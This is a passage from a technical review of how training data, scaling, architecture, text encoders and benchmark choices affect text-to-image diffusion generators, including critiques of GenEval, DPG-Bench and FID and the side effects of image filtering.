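On GenEval, the later GRPO stage seems to raise scores much more than fine-tuning on chosen images does. GRPO added 0.32 to SD 3.5 Medium's score, while Fine-T2I added 0.06 to SDXL's and 0.09 to LlamaGen's. These are different models, though, and GRPO had an advantage because it trained directly on the detector that GenEval uses for scoring. GRPO also reduced the variety among pictures from the same prompt by about a third.

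The answer is less clear for looks. Zhang and Liu didn't ask people to rate the pictures. Alchemist improved the looks of SD 3.5 Medium less than those of the older models. Startsev and colleagues suspect that the newer models had already received some fine-tuning, which would leave less for a curated set to add, although SD 3.5 Large still gained about as much as SDXL. No published experiment seems to have people judge pictures from the same generator after quality-tuning alone, preference training alone and both together.

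The later stages also depend on choices about data. Even when a model learns from its own pictures, someone has to choose the prompts, and that choice affects what it learns to draw. Position prompts made up 41 percent of the prompts sampled in the GRPO training, which may be one reason that skill improved so much. In a smaller experiment, Zhang and Liu trained SD 3.5 Medium only on position prompts. After 26,000 generated pictures, the success rate had risen only from 17 to about 25 percent. After 78,000, it reached 53 percent for objects that had appeared in the training prompts, but only 40 percent when neither object had.

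## What do model size and architecture add when the data stay the same?

The experiments on filtering, captions and fine-tuning mostly changed the data and kept the network the same. *LACON* also compared two network sizes on the same images. Luma AI, a company that makes image and video generators, has since tested six sizes.

### How many images a network needs

In *ABRA*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained denoisers with 60 million to 2 billion parameters on the same 100 million web images, using a mix of new and original captions. They also kept the autoencoder, text encoder and optimizer the same. The largest run used about 10²² FLOPs, roughly a fifth of the estimate for Mage-Flow's pretraining.

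The loss fell along a smooth power law as compute increased, and each budget had a best size. If the network is too large, the budget runs out before it has seen enough images. If it is too small, it gains little from further training. The best balance was about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual rule for language models. (Each cell of the image grid is a token, and in this study a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 1,024 of them.) For a compute budget of *C* FLOPs, the best number of parameters *N* and of image tokens *D* are roughly

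N = 0.0239·√C and D = 4.75·√C

| Compute (FLOPs) | Parameters | Images of 512 by 512 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 240 million | 46 million |
| 10²¹ | 760 million | 150 million |
| 10²² | 2.4 billion | 460 million |

A tenfold budget therefore calls for about three times the parameters and three times the images, counting repeats.

The best model size depends on how much compute is available, which helps to explain an apparent conflict in older work. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022), which introduced the diffusion Transformer, found that larger networks used compute more efficiently on every measure it tested. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*, a study from Amazon, found that smaller networks did.

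Training at higher resolution takes more tokens per parameter but fewer pictures. In a test with networks of up to 500 million parameters, the best number of tokens per parameter rose from 165 at 256 by 256 pixels to 247 at 768 by 768. The larger picture has nine times as many tokens, so a 500-million-parameter network needs about 320 million pictures at the lower resolution and 54 million at the higher one. A developer can therefore filter pictures more strictly when training at high resolution.

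### The loss that no network can remove

Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chimera*, a study from Adobe, fitted a formula for the loss to 36 training runs on small images:

loss = 0.126 + 5.28/N^0.315 + 33.8/D^0.336

Here *N* counts only the parameters that the network uses for each token. Suppose a network uses 1 billion parameters and trains on 83 billion image tokens, the best split of its compute budget under this formula. (This is 83 tokens per parameter, four times the rule for language models. Luma's team found a ratio twice as high as 83 at the same resolution.) The second term is then 0.0077 and the third is 0.0072. Making the network ten times larger would lower the loss by 0.0040, and training on ten times as many images would lower it by 0.0039. Each change takes ten times the compute and reduces only one of the two terms.

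The first term, 0.126, stays the same however large the training budget is. It is the loss of a perfect denoiser, so it depends on the images, captions, autoencoder and training objective, but not on the denoiser's size or design. Betker's claim describes this limit, because a generator that had already reached it would gain nothing from a bigger or better denoiser.

It isn't clear how far away the limit is. In Adobe's example, the network accounts for only about a tenth of the loss, but that tenth might include most of what people notice in a picture. Luma's runs don't locate the limit, because the fitted curve levels off at 0.39 when the fit includes the smallest network and at 0.005 when it doesn't. The loss at the largest budget is about 0.60.

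### The cost of a wrong balance

On Luma's fitted curve, a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 9 percent, so small differences in loss matter. Chickering and colleagues found that, at a fixed compute budget, training on twice the best number of tokens per parameter raised the loss by less than 0.5 percent. In one set of language models, doing the same raised it by about 4 percent. They call overtraining "nearly free", which is slightly generous, since a developer would need about 1.4 times the compute to lower the loss by 0.5 percent. But the overtrained network is also about 30 percent smaller, which makes it cheaper to run each time someone uses it.

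Undertraining did far more harm, and the team advises developers to err toward a smaller network and more data. But part of this penalty may come from the method. The team treated early snapshots of each run as undertrained networks and measured a running average of the parameters over roughly the previous 10,000 steps. At a tenth of the best ratio, a run has completed only about 10,000 steps, so the average still includes much of the untrained network. By contrast, Adobe's formula gives nearly the same penalty for a ratio ten times too low as for one ten times too high.

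The best balance of tokens to parameters also depends on what the developer measures. It was 182 tokens per parameter for FID, 153 for CLIPScore, which measures how well the picture matches the text, and 294 for CMMD, which, like FID, measures the distance between generated and real images. With each tenfold increase in compute, the best ratio rose by about a third for FID and fell by about a tenth for CLIPScore. A developer with a growing budget should therefore put more of the increase into images if FID matters most, and more into the network if CLIPScore does.

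Chickering and colleagues tested each network at its own best guidance strength. Larger networks needed less guidance, so using one setting for all of them would have ranked them wrongly.

### An earlier study that favoured larger networks

In *Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers* (2024), Liang, He and colleagues had concluded that the network should grow faster than the training data as compute increases. For a thousandfold increase in compute, their formula gives a network 51 times larger and 20 times more data. Luma's formula gives a network 31 times larger and 33 times more data.

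Liang and colleagues fitted their formula to budgets between 10¹⁷ and 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, all below Luma's range, so a small error in the slope would produce a large error at commercial scale. They also trained one network of about a billion parameters with 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and its loss matched their prediction. But they trained no other size at that budget, so the match doesn't show that this size was the right one. Adobe's runs overlap with both ranges and, like Luma's, indicate that the two should grow at nearly the same rate.

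Liang and colleagues also used their method to compare two designs on the same data. One puts the words and image tokens into a single sequence, while the other keeps them separate and uses cross-attention to pass information from the words to the image. The loss fell with compute C as C^(−0.0273) in the first design and as C^(−0.0385) in the second. If those exponents held, the compute advantage of cross-attention would roughly double with every tenfold increase in compute, much as the Transformer's advantage over older language models grew with scale. However, the team warns against generalizing, since Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use more elaborate single-sequence designs and perform very well.

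They then kept the images and the network and replaced the long captions with short lists of tags:

long captions: FID = 2,260,000·C^(−0.234)

tags: FID = 1,060,000·C^(−0.216)

The curves for tags and long captions cross at about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, so the captions made almost no difference to FID at the budgets the team tested. But if the curves continue to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, a network trained on tags would need about 1.8 times the compute to match one trained on long captions. Although this is a long extrapolation, it suggests that good captions may become more valuable as compute grows, whereas the best filter becomes looser.

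### Changing the network and the data in one study

Amazon's team trained denoisers of 0.4 to 4 billion parameters and used datasets of up to 600 million images. They scored the results with TIFA, in which a vision model answers questions about whether a picture shows what the prompt asked for. Their main comparison used the U-Nets of two Stable Diffusion versions, SD2 and SDXL, with the same 250 million images, autoencoder and text encoder:

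| Denoiser | Parameters | Operations per prediction, in billions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD2 | 0.9 billion | 86 | The baseline |
| SD2, widened | 2.2 billion | 219 | Better after the same number of steps, but slower progress for the compute |
| SDXL | 2.4 billion | 198 | Reaches a TIFA score of 0.82 in a third of the steps that the widened SD2 needs |
| SDXL, narrowed | 0.4 billion | 35 | Still better than SD2 |
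| SDXL, fewer Transformer blocks | 1.3 billion | 143 | About as good as SDXL |
| SDXL, wider and deeper | 4.1 billion | 346 | Only slightly better than SDXL |

(Each operation here is a multiplication and an addition.)

The widened SD2 and SDXL are nearly the same size, so the difference between them comes from design. SDXL needs a third of the steps, and each step uses about 10 percent less compute, which gives a compute multiplier of roughly 3.3. Even the narrowed SDXL beats SD2, with less than half the parameters and about 40 percent of the computation.

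SDXL's advantage comes largely from where it uses cross-attention, which connects the prompt's words to the image. SD2 uses it even on its finest grid, while SDXL uses it only after shrinking the grid and puts most of its Transformer blocks, which contain the cross-attention, at the coarsest level. Whether a picture matches its prompt depends mostly on large objects, so the team argues it makes sense to use computation on the picture as a whole. Adding Transformer blocks also improved the match with the prompt more, per added parameter, than widening the layers did.

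Transformers without a U-Net did worse in this study. After 250,000 steps, a Transformer with 0.9 billion parameters scored 0.78, and SD2's U-Net scored 0.80. The team attributed this to the Transformer's lack of inductive bias, but they had tested only one family of Transformers. In a follow-up, *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation*, a different Transformer with 2.3 billion parameters beat SDXL's U-Net under controlled conditions. A finding that one architecture beats another may therefore be reversed when someone tests a better version of the losing architecture.

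The team first filtered a billion web images down to 250 million. SD2 followed prompts about as well after training on the filtered set as on the full one, and the average aesthetic score of its pictures rose from 5.07 to 5.20. The model trained on the unfiltered set scored higher on two other automatic measures, but those scores were misleading. It often drew pictures with writing on them, like internet memes, and the writing raised its scores.

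Adding synthetic captions to the 250 million images raised SD2's TIFA score from 0.810 to 0.835 after 250,000 steps, although FID worsened slightly, from 17.9 to 18.9. The U-Nets in the study varied in design and ranged from 0.4 to 4 billion parameters, but after 600,000 steps they all had TIFA scores between about 0.82 and 0.85. Better captions therefore raised one small network's score by nearly as much as the gap between the best and worst U-Nets.

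*On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* also counts the image-noun pairs in each dataset, as a measure of how much a model can learn from it. The unfiltered billion images have 7.1 billion pairs. A combination of two cleaned datasets with synthetic captions has 7.3 billion pairs from 610 million images, and gave much better results. The paper concludes that quality and diversity matter more than the number of images.

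Model design still mattered when the data improved. SDXL reached 0.82 about 2.5 times faster with the combined dataset than with the 250 million images alone. SD2 also improved a lot, but SDXL kept its lead, so a developer could benefit from both better data and a better design.

### What the autoencoder loses

Few parts of a generator set as firm a limit as the autoencoder. Dai and colleagues, who tuned Emu on 2,000 images, had first improved this part. The usual autoencoder at the time turned each block of 8 by 8 pixels into four numbers, called channels. A block has 192 colour values, so this is 48 times fewer. With 16 channels it is 12 times fewer:

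| Channels | PSNR (higher is better) | FID of the rebuilt pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.64 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 30.95 | 0.19 |
| 16 | 34.00 | 0.06 |

PSNR measures how closely a rebuilt picture matches the original:

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(M² / mean squared error)

where *M* is the largest value a pixel can have. Going from 28.64 to 34.00 therefore cuts the squared error by a factor of 3.4. The team noticed the losses of the 4-channel version most in small objects.

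This test measures how well the autoencoder reproduces a picture, not how well a generator makes one. More channels also give the denoiser more to predict, so they don't necessarily improve the generated pictures. Amazon's team did test generated pictures, but to see the effect of a better-trained autoencoder rather than one with more channels. They trained the same SD2 denoiser on the same images with SD2's autoencoder and with SDXL's, which was better trained. The version with SDXL's autoencoder was clearly better on all five of their measures.

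### What the network learns to predict

The training objective can matter as much as the network. Liang and colleagues trained a small Transformer on one dataset of generated pictures with several objectives. With flow matching, the best of these, they changed only how often training used each noise level. Concentrating on the middle levels instead of using all levels equally often improved FID from 44.8 to 36.3, with the same number of training steps.

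Representation alignment, or REPA, adds a second objective. Yu and colleagues introduced it in 2024 after observing that a denoiser spends much of its training learning to recognise what is in a picture, which existing vision models already do well. REPA lets the denoiser learn this from such a model:

loss = denoising error − λ · average similarity between P(hₙ) and yₙ

Here *hₙ* is the denoiser's internal description of patch *n* of the noisy picture, *yₙ* is the vision model's description of the same patch in the clean picture, *P* is a small layer that translates the first into the second, and *λ* sets the weight of the second objective. On ImageNet, Yu and colleagues needed fewer than 400,000 training steps to match the results of a standard Transformer trained for 7 million steps, a speed-up of more than 17 times.

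*What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) found that a vision model's usefulness as a teacher depends on the spatial structure of its descriptions, meaning how patches in different places relate to one another. A simple measure of that structure predicted the generator's FID much better than the teacher's object-recognition accuracy did.

This led to an improved version, iREPA, which takes fewer than four lines of code. *MiniDog* (2026), a report on training a small generator of dog pictures, gives the details. First, *P* becomes a convolution over 3-by-3 groups of patches, so it preserves the relations between neighbours. Second, the teacher's description *xₙ* of each patch becomes

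(xₙ − 0.7·x̄) / (s + 0.000001)

where *x̄* and *s* are the average and standard deviation over all patches in the picture. Subtracting most of the average removes what the patches have in common (for example, that they all belong to a picture of a dog) and so brings out the differences between them. These changes sped up training further with a range of teachers and network designs.

REPA leaves the generator's images and captions unchanged, so it counts as an improvement to the recipe. But the teacher was trained on its own set of images, often far larger than ImageNet, so part of the benefit comes from that data, as it does with captioning models.

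### A better Transformer on the same images

Small changes inside the denoiser can also help. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a way to handle the few tokens whose internal values grow abnormally large. With the same 24.7 million synthetic images and 10,000 training steps, the change raised the GenEval score from 42.6 to 46.6 out of 100 and the DPG-Bench score from 74.3 to 75.4, with only slightly more computation. The GenEval gain, part of which could be random variation, is larger than that from *LACON*'s best filter and smaller than that from synthetic captions in the Stable Diffusion 3 test.

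Adobe's team redesigned the whole denoiser. They built four networks that each use about 2 billion parameters per token, trained them on the same data, and measured how much compute each one needed to reach the same loss:

| Design | Compute needed (FLOPs) | Multiplier over Wan 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1, an existing design from Alibaba | 4.29 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| Z-Image, a newer one | 3.75 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 |
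| Chimera, simpler version | 2.55 × 10²⁰ | 1.7 |
| Chimera, complete | 0.63 × 10²⁰ | 6.8 |

The simpler version gets its advantage mainly from replacing attention in three out of four layers. These layers process the tokens in order and keep a fixed-size summary, while small convolutions add information about nearby tokens.

The complete version adds a mixture of experts, new connections between layers, and rules for adjusting the learning rate and other settings as the network grows. It stores 11 billion parameters but uses only 2 billion for each token, so part of the 6.8-fold gain comes from size, even though the computation per token hardly changes. Another part may come from better-tuned settings, because Ge and colleagues show that the best learning rate changes with network size without such rules. The table reports only the loss, and the team didn't ask people to compare pictures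 from the four networks.

Even so, 1.7 and 6.8 are substantial compared with the rough multipliers of 1.2 to 4.3 for *LACON*'s best filter. Patel and Han's experiment combined several years of recipes with several years of datasets, and there seems to be no equivalent for image generators.

### How large the text encoder has to be

A denoiser can only follow a prompt if the text encoder gives it a usable description. In 2022, the Google team behind the image generator Imagen reported that enlarging the text encoder improved image quality and the match with the prompt much more than enlarging the denoiser did. Imagen's encoder was T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text. Many later generators also used T5-XXL.

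Work in 2025 complicated this result. Researchers trained much smaller text encoders to imitate T5-XXL and judged them by the pictures a generator made from their output. An encoder 50 times smaller than T5-XXL gave pictures of comparable quality.

These findings are compatible because much of what T5-XXL has learned about language is irrelevant to pictures, and a small encoder can hold the rest. But the small encoder learned from the large one, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could have done without the large one from the start.

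Luma's team used the same text encoder throughout, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and left it out of both the parameter and compute counts. The rule of 200 tokens per parameter therefore applies only to the denoiser. The team expects that a different encoder would change the results.

### Cheaper pictures and new abilities

Some of these improvements only reduce the compute needed for training, and compute multipliers describe them well. A developer without SDXL's arrangement of cross-attention could get a similar TIFA score by training a worse U-Net for longer, at least up to a point.

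Other architectural changes let a generator do something that more training would not achieve. The 16-channel autoencoder is one example, and Chimera's treatment of long sequences may be another. A 4096-by-4096-pixel picture has about 65,000 tokens if each token covers 16 by 16 pixels. That is 16 times as many as a 1024-by-1024-pixel picture has, so ordinary attention has to compare 256 times as many pairs of tokens. On a sequence of 255,000 tokens, Chimera ran 2.14 times as fast as a matched network with ordinary attention, and it could fit sequences 1.68 times as long on one 80-gigabyte processor.

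Chimera also has no fixed code for each token's position. Most Transformers do, so a picture or video larger than any in training gives them combinations of positions they weren't trained on. Adobe's team trained its model only on pictures of about 1024 by 1024 pixels, and it could still draw coherent ones at two and four times the width. The team shows examples of these pictures but no measurements. Video clips six times as long as those in training had an FID only 6.5 percent worse, compared with more than 50 percent for two other models.

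A developer could also teach a model to draw large pictures by collecting large pictures, so data and design are partly interchangeable here. But curation can't replace a good autoencoder, because selecting images for fine detail helps little if the autoencoder then removes that detail.

### Why released systems settle so little

The fairly small Qwen-Image-2.1 could have succeeded for several reasons, and other released generators are no easier to compare. They range from about 6 billion parameters for Z-Image to about 80 billion for Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0, which uses 13 billion for each token, but they also differ in data and design.

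Training compute is just as hard to interpret. Ge and colleagues trained their final model in the equivalent of about 600 days on a single H100 processor, and put the figure for Z-Image-Turbo, a fast version of Z-Image, at about 12,400. They report that the two are competitive on GenEval and DPG-Bench. Chimera's design explains only part of this roughly 20-fold difference in compute. When Adobe's team trained both designs on the same data, the complete Chimera reached the same loss with about a sixth of the compute that Z-Image's design needed. The rest must have other causes, such as Adobe's own training images or abilities of Z-Image that the two benchmarks don't test.

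Outsiders can't even list the differences between closed generators. OpenAI and Google, for example, haven't published the number of parameters or the training images for theirs. Both companies build their generators on large multimodal models, which also process text and interpret pictures. Google's Nano Banana belongs to the Gemini family. Such a generator may draw a rare instrument correctly because the network is huge, because its training data included an encyclopedia, or because it can reason about the prompt before it draws.

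## Can curation raise the scores and still make the generator worse?

Most published comparisons of training data rely on GenEval, DPG-Bench and FID, and a developer can improve these scores without making a generator better. Training on pictures that resemble the test improves the score more than the skill it is meant to measure. If a filter removes something the test doesn't cover, the generator loses an ability while its score stays the same or improves.

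### Training pictures that resemble the test

After pretraining, the generator in *BLIP3-o* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) still drew complex gestures, common objects, landmarks and short text badly. For each weakness, the team used GPT-4o to make about 10,000 prompt-picture pairs. They added others based on prompts from existing collections and released all of them, about 60,000 pairs, as BLIP3o-60k. They report that fine-tuning on this dataset quickly improved how the pictures looked and how well they matched the prompt.

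Some of these pairs have prompts that follow GenEval's templates, according to Xie, Darrell and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models*. To see how much this mattered, they fine-tuned Harmon, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with and without those pairs:

| Fine-tuning | GenEval (out of 100) | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 80.9 |
| Pictures made by Midjourney | 74.8 | 80.9 |
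| BLIP3o-60k | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| BLIP3o-60k without the GenEval-like pairs | 80.9 | 85.2 |
| Midjourney pictures, with RecA | 85.7 | 87.2 |

The full set raised the GenEval score by 12 points. Without the test-like pairs, the gain was 8 points, so about a third of it depended on those pairs. Removing them did not change the DPG-Bench score, which suggests that they mostly taught the model to handle GenEval's kind of prompt. They may also have improved its ability to count and place objects, but only a test with differently worded prompts could show how much. The remaining 8 points seem more likely to reflect real improvement, because the DPG-Bench score also rose by more than 4 points.

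The last row is evidence for training methods over data. RecA, Xie and colleagues' own method, replaces a picture's caption with the model's internal description of the picture, then trains the model to rebuild the picture from that description. On the same Midjourney pictures, RecA scored 11 GenEval points higher than ordinary fine-tuning. That is a larger gain than BLIP3o-60k produced without its test-like pairs.

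### A judge that has aged

GenEval's object detector was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and newer generators don't always draw objects as they appear there. The detector recognized a dining table by Stable Diffusion 2.1, a 2022 model, but misclassified one by Bagel, a 2025 model, as a bench. It also has trouble with a suitcase under a table, because it infers positions from the boxes around the two objects, which overlap.

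To measure the effect, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected 23,226 human judgments of pictures by eight generators, three for each picture. These are the results for six of them, with GenEval's short prompts and with expanded versions:

| Generator | Detector, short prompts | People, short prompts | Detector, expanded | People, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
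| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| SD 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

The detector's scores were roughly right for the two oldest models, but 17.7 points too low for Gemini on short prompts. With expanded prompts, Qwen-Image scored 7.6 points higher than FLUX.1-dev, although people found the two about equally accurate. These errors are much larger than the improvements of 2 or 3 points that papers often report on this benchmark.

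So a developer could raise the score by favouring training images that look like COCO, even if people saw no improvement. Something similar may have happened in the reinforcement learning that Zhang and Liu studied, which raised SD 3.5 Medium to 95 on GenEval by training directly on the detector's results. Gemini's pictures score only 82 with the detector, although people accept nearly all of them. The trained model had probably learned both to follow prompts better and to draw in a way that the detector recognises.

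The problem is smaller when an experiment compares two versions of one small generator, because the detector's errors are probably similar for both, but it grows if the filter also changes the style of the pictures.

*EPIC* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to recheck 227 pictures that the original GenEval had marked wrong, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them. The check covered only rejected pictures, so it doesn't show how often GenEval's detector accepts a bad one.

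Kamath and colleagues built a harder replacement, also called GenEval 2. Half of its 40 objects are from outside COCO, and each of its 800 prompts combines 3 to 10 elements, such as an object, a colour, a number or an action. A picture satisfies the prompt only if every element is correct. If a generator gets each element right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will satisfy a ten-element prompt only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). The best generator they tested satisfied 35.8 percent of the prompts overall. An automatic judge checks each element separately, and the team expects this method to stay reliable for longer than a single verdict on the whole picture.

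DPG-Bench scores can also be misleading. BLIP3-o scored 81.6, below the 84.2 of an older model, Janus Pro. But when Chen and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures from the two models for about 1,000 of the benchmark's prompts, the viewers preferred BLIP3-o's for both looks and prompt match. *DynEval* (2026) also gives examples of DPG-Bench scores that disagree with human ratings, and proposes a judge that rates prompt match and picture quality together.

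FID has a different flaw. On MJHQ-30K, the collection of Midjourney images that many teams use, it mostly measures how much a generator's pictures resemble Midjourney's, so a filter that selects for that look will improve the score. Chen and colleagues measured GPT-4o's pictures against this collection and got an FID of about 30. *LACON*'s small models scored better, between 11 and 16, though hardly anyone would prefer their pictures to GPT-4o's.

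### Better exam results from a questionable filter

A common way to filter web text is to train a classifier to tell a small collection of good text from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages it scores highest. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025), an Apple paper first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*, shows that the common explanation for why this works, that the kept pages resemble the good collection, is wrong.

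Language models with 350 million parameters generally got better at answering school science questions when they were trained on stricter selections. But their loss on the good collection itself typically fell at first and then rose. For two of the collections, a model trained on strictly filtered pages was worse at predicting good text than one trained on unfiltered pages.

The reason lies in what the classifier computes. If a document has probability *g* in the good collection and *w* on the web, an ideal classifier gives it the score

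s = g / (g + w)

A document with *g* = 10 and *w* = 5, in some small unit, scores 0.67, while one with *g* = 2 and *w* = 0.2 scores 0.91, even though the first is five times as typical of good text. The filter therefore favours text that is unusual on the web, even if it is also fairly unusual in the good collection.

This helps on exams. In one experiment, the team built a "good" collection large enough to train on without repetition, and a model trained on it answered 50.1 percent of the questions correctly. They then used the collection only as the classifier's example of good text and trained a model on the top 1 percent of web pages, which scored 53.8 percent. The filter had in effect also discarded the parts of the good collection that looked like noisy web text.

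The higher exam scores are real, but they don't show that the filter found better text in general. Nait Saada and colleagues suggest a stricter test, in which dataset A is better than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B's text at least as well as a model trained on B does. When they scrambled some of the documents, datasets with fewer scrambled documents mostly passed this test against datasets with more, although completely unscrambled text was an exception. The classifier's selections did not show this pattern when compared with lower-scoring text. The researchers conclude that such filters are good for removing bad text on a large scale, but that developers shouldn't use them to select a tiny "golden" set.

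Someone could run the same test on images by training one generator on those with high aesthetic scores and another on those with low scores, then comparing how well each removes noise from the low-scoring images.

### How a safety filter changed who appeared in pictures

The best-documented side effect of filtering images comes from OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022). OpenAI wanted to keep violent and sexual pictures out of DALL-E 2's training set, so it set its classifiers to catch nearly all of them, accepting many false alarms. The classifiers removed about 5 percent of the data, mostly images that didn't break any rule.

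To check the effect, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy produced mostly images of men, while the filtered copy produced almost only images of men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. It suspected that the web shows women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might be biased. It gave similar explanations a year later in its *DALL·E 3 System Card*. The ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by only about 9 percent (0.86/0.94 = 0.91), which seems small next to the change in the pictures. Perhaps the effect was stronger among pictures of executives, or the sampling method exaggerated it.

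GenEval couldn't have caught this, since it doesn't check who appears in a picture.

OpenAI gave some of the remaining images more weight in training to correct the bias without bringing the explicit pictures back. For example, if a filter removes 50 percent of the cat images and 75 percent of the dog images from a collection that is half cats and half dogs, two thirds of the remaining images show cats. Counting the training loss on each remaining dog image twice restores the balance.

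For real images nobody has to name the categories. OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and used the weight

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier puts the probability of "unfiltered" at 0.8, the image gets a weight of four. This reweighting works only if the classifier isn't too accurate. A perfect one would learn the filter's exact rule and give every surviving image the same weight, which would change nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that detects only broad categories that have become rarer, such as pictures of women.

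With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were both within 1 percent of their original values. After fine-tuning with them, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased prompts. But reweighting can't restore a subject if the filter removed every picture of it. It also leaves the bias of the original data in place, including the unfiltered model's preference for male executives.

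OpenAI later reduced some of that remaining bias without changing the training data. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique for prompts such as "firefighter" that mention a person without giving race or gender. With it, users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds.

Curation can also bring benefits that the usual scores don't measure. When OpenAI tested earlier versions of DALL-E 2 on 50,000 training prompts, it found a few hundred pictures that copied training images. All of the copied images had near-duplicates in the training set, such as the same drawing of a clock at one, two and three o'clock. OpenAI then removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the data, and the search for copies found none. People also slightly preferred the new model's pictures, although OpenAI had worried that removing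 so much data would make the model worse.

### What happens to rare subjects

An extra filter caused a similar hidden loss in MOSS-Image. It ruined the model's ability to draw text but hardly changed its DPG-Bench score. Losses on rare subjects are harder to detect, because a test would need prompts for thousands of them.

*LACON* compares its best filtered model, trained on 65 percent of the images, with a model trained on all the images, with quality labels. The filtered model had a noticeable gap in its knowledge of a few unusual subjects, including a morpho butterfly and mineral terraces. The paper attributes this to the filter discarding relevant pictures.

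The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the team shows a few pairs of pictures and no measurements. The two models also differ in their labels, so a fair test would include the model trained on all the images without labels.

Such a mild filter also may not do much damage. If the collection had 200 pictures of morpho butterflies and the filter kept 65 percent of them, as it did for images overall, 130 would remain. A large gap would require the filter to reject butterflies far more often than other subjects. The team could have checked for this by counting captions before and after filtering. The strictest filter, which keeps 5 percent, would leave only about 10 of the 200 even without any bias.

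Text filters carry a similar risk. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites evidence that classifiers trained to recognise quality may remove good writing in dialect or colloquial language.

### Whose taste does an aesthetic score reflect?

An aesthetic filter applies one set of preferences to the whole training set. The best-known scorer, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, was used to select training data for Stable Diffusion. About 1.2 billion images passed its loosest published threshold, 4.5, but only about 625,000, or one in 1,900 of those, passed at 6.5. When so few images pass, even a slight preference for one style can determine most of the selection.

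*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) audits this scorer. The researchers ran it on images it had selected from the web and on two art collections, including 249,351 works from the Metropolitan Museum of Art that span more than 5,000 years. They compared images scoring above and below 6.5 and found, among other things, that photorealistic images tended to score higher. A filter based on this scorer would therefore tend to remove art that isn't meant to look like a photograph.

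*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) tested how controlled changes to single images affected the scores from four scorers, including LAION's. It found that the scores favored image fidelity rather than particular groups of people. It also cites an audit that found clear demographic effects. When developers trained generators to score higher on PickScore, a model of human preferences, the rate of sexual content in pictures of women rose by 19 percent.

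Both results can be right. A score may barely change when only one attribute of a picture is altered, but real pictures of different people also differ in lighting, clothing, pose and style, and a filter or training process can respond to any of those differences. The single-image test does not measure which collections a filter would let in, a limitation acknowledged in its paper.

### Krea's rules for pretraining

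Krea based its data policy on these concerns. In their June 2026 report, Lee and colleagues argue that many generators have converged on a narrow set of default looks, and that selecting images by aesthetic or quality score contributes to this bias. They defend keeping deliberately blurred photographs, which such scores reject, as well as some pictures that really are bad. If the caption describes the flaw accurately, the model learns what the flaw looks like, and a user can steer away from it.

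They remove only five kinds of image from the pretraining set:

- duplicates, and subjects that appear too often
- pictures whose important features captioning models consistently miss
- pictures that cause unwanted habits or visible flaws
- pictures too complex to learn from at low resolution
- AI-generated pictures

These rules concern what a model will learn from a picture more than the picture's beauty. A page of small text, for instance, may be useful later but is unreadable at 256 by 256 pixels.

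The ban on AI-generated pictures is the most contentious rule. Lee and colleagues attribute the bias they saw to such pictures being easier to learn, which "effectively imposes an upper bound on model quality". They trained their own classifiers to detect AI-generated pictures. According to AI Engineer, Lee called synthetic looks unusually sticky. Learning from another generator quickly gives attractive results, but the new model also picks up a recognisable appearance. Lee also admitted that copying another model is less satisfying as research.

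The ban applies only to pretraining, and Krea's description of the released model lists "synthetic data generated through proprietary methods" among its training data. Krea 2 reached the top ten of Artificial Analysis' ranking, so a generator can do well under these rules, but this doesn't show that Krea 2 would have done worse with an aesthetic filter.

### The case for aesthetic filters and AI-generated pictures

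Many successful developers filter training images by aesthetic score, which Krea avoids. Microsoft's team did so for Mage-Flow, and Tencent discarded more than 55 percent of its raw images for HunyuanImage 3.0, partly on that basis. These teams can argue that most people want an attractive picture without having to ask for one, and that training on images nobody wants to imitate costs money. *LACON*'s own experiments also support mild filtering when there are no quality labels.

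According to *LACON*, ByteDance trained detectors to find defects in the training images for its Seedream generator, then left the defective part of each image out of the training loss. The model can still learn from the rest of a photograph that has a watermark in one corner.

Chen and colleagues disagree with Krea about training on AI-generated pictures. They found that their model "learns more effectively from AI-generated images than from real images". Both teams seem to have noticed that synthetic pictures are easy to learn, and drawn opposite conclusions. Chen and colleagues wanted to fix specific weaknesses with 60,000 examples, so fast learning helped. Krea wanted variety from a very large training set, where whatever the model learns fastest can crowd out the rest.

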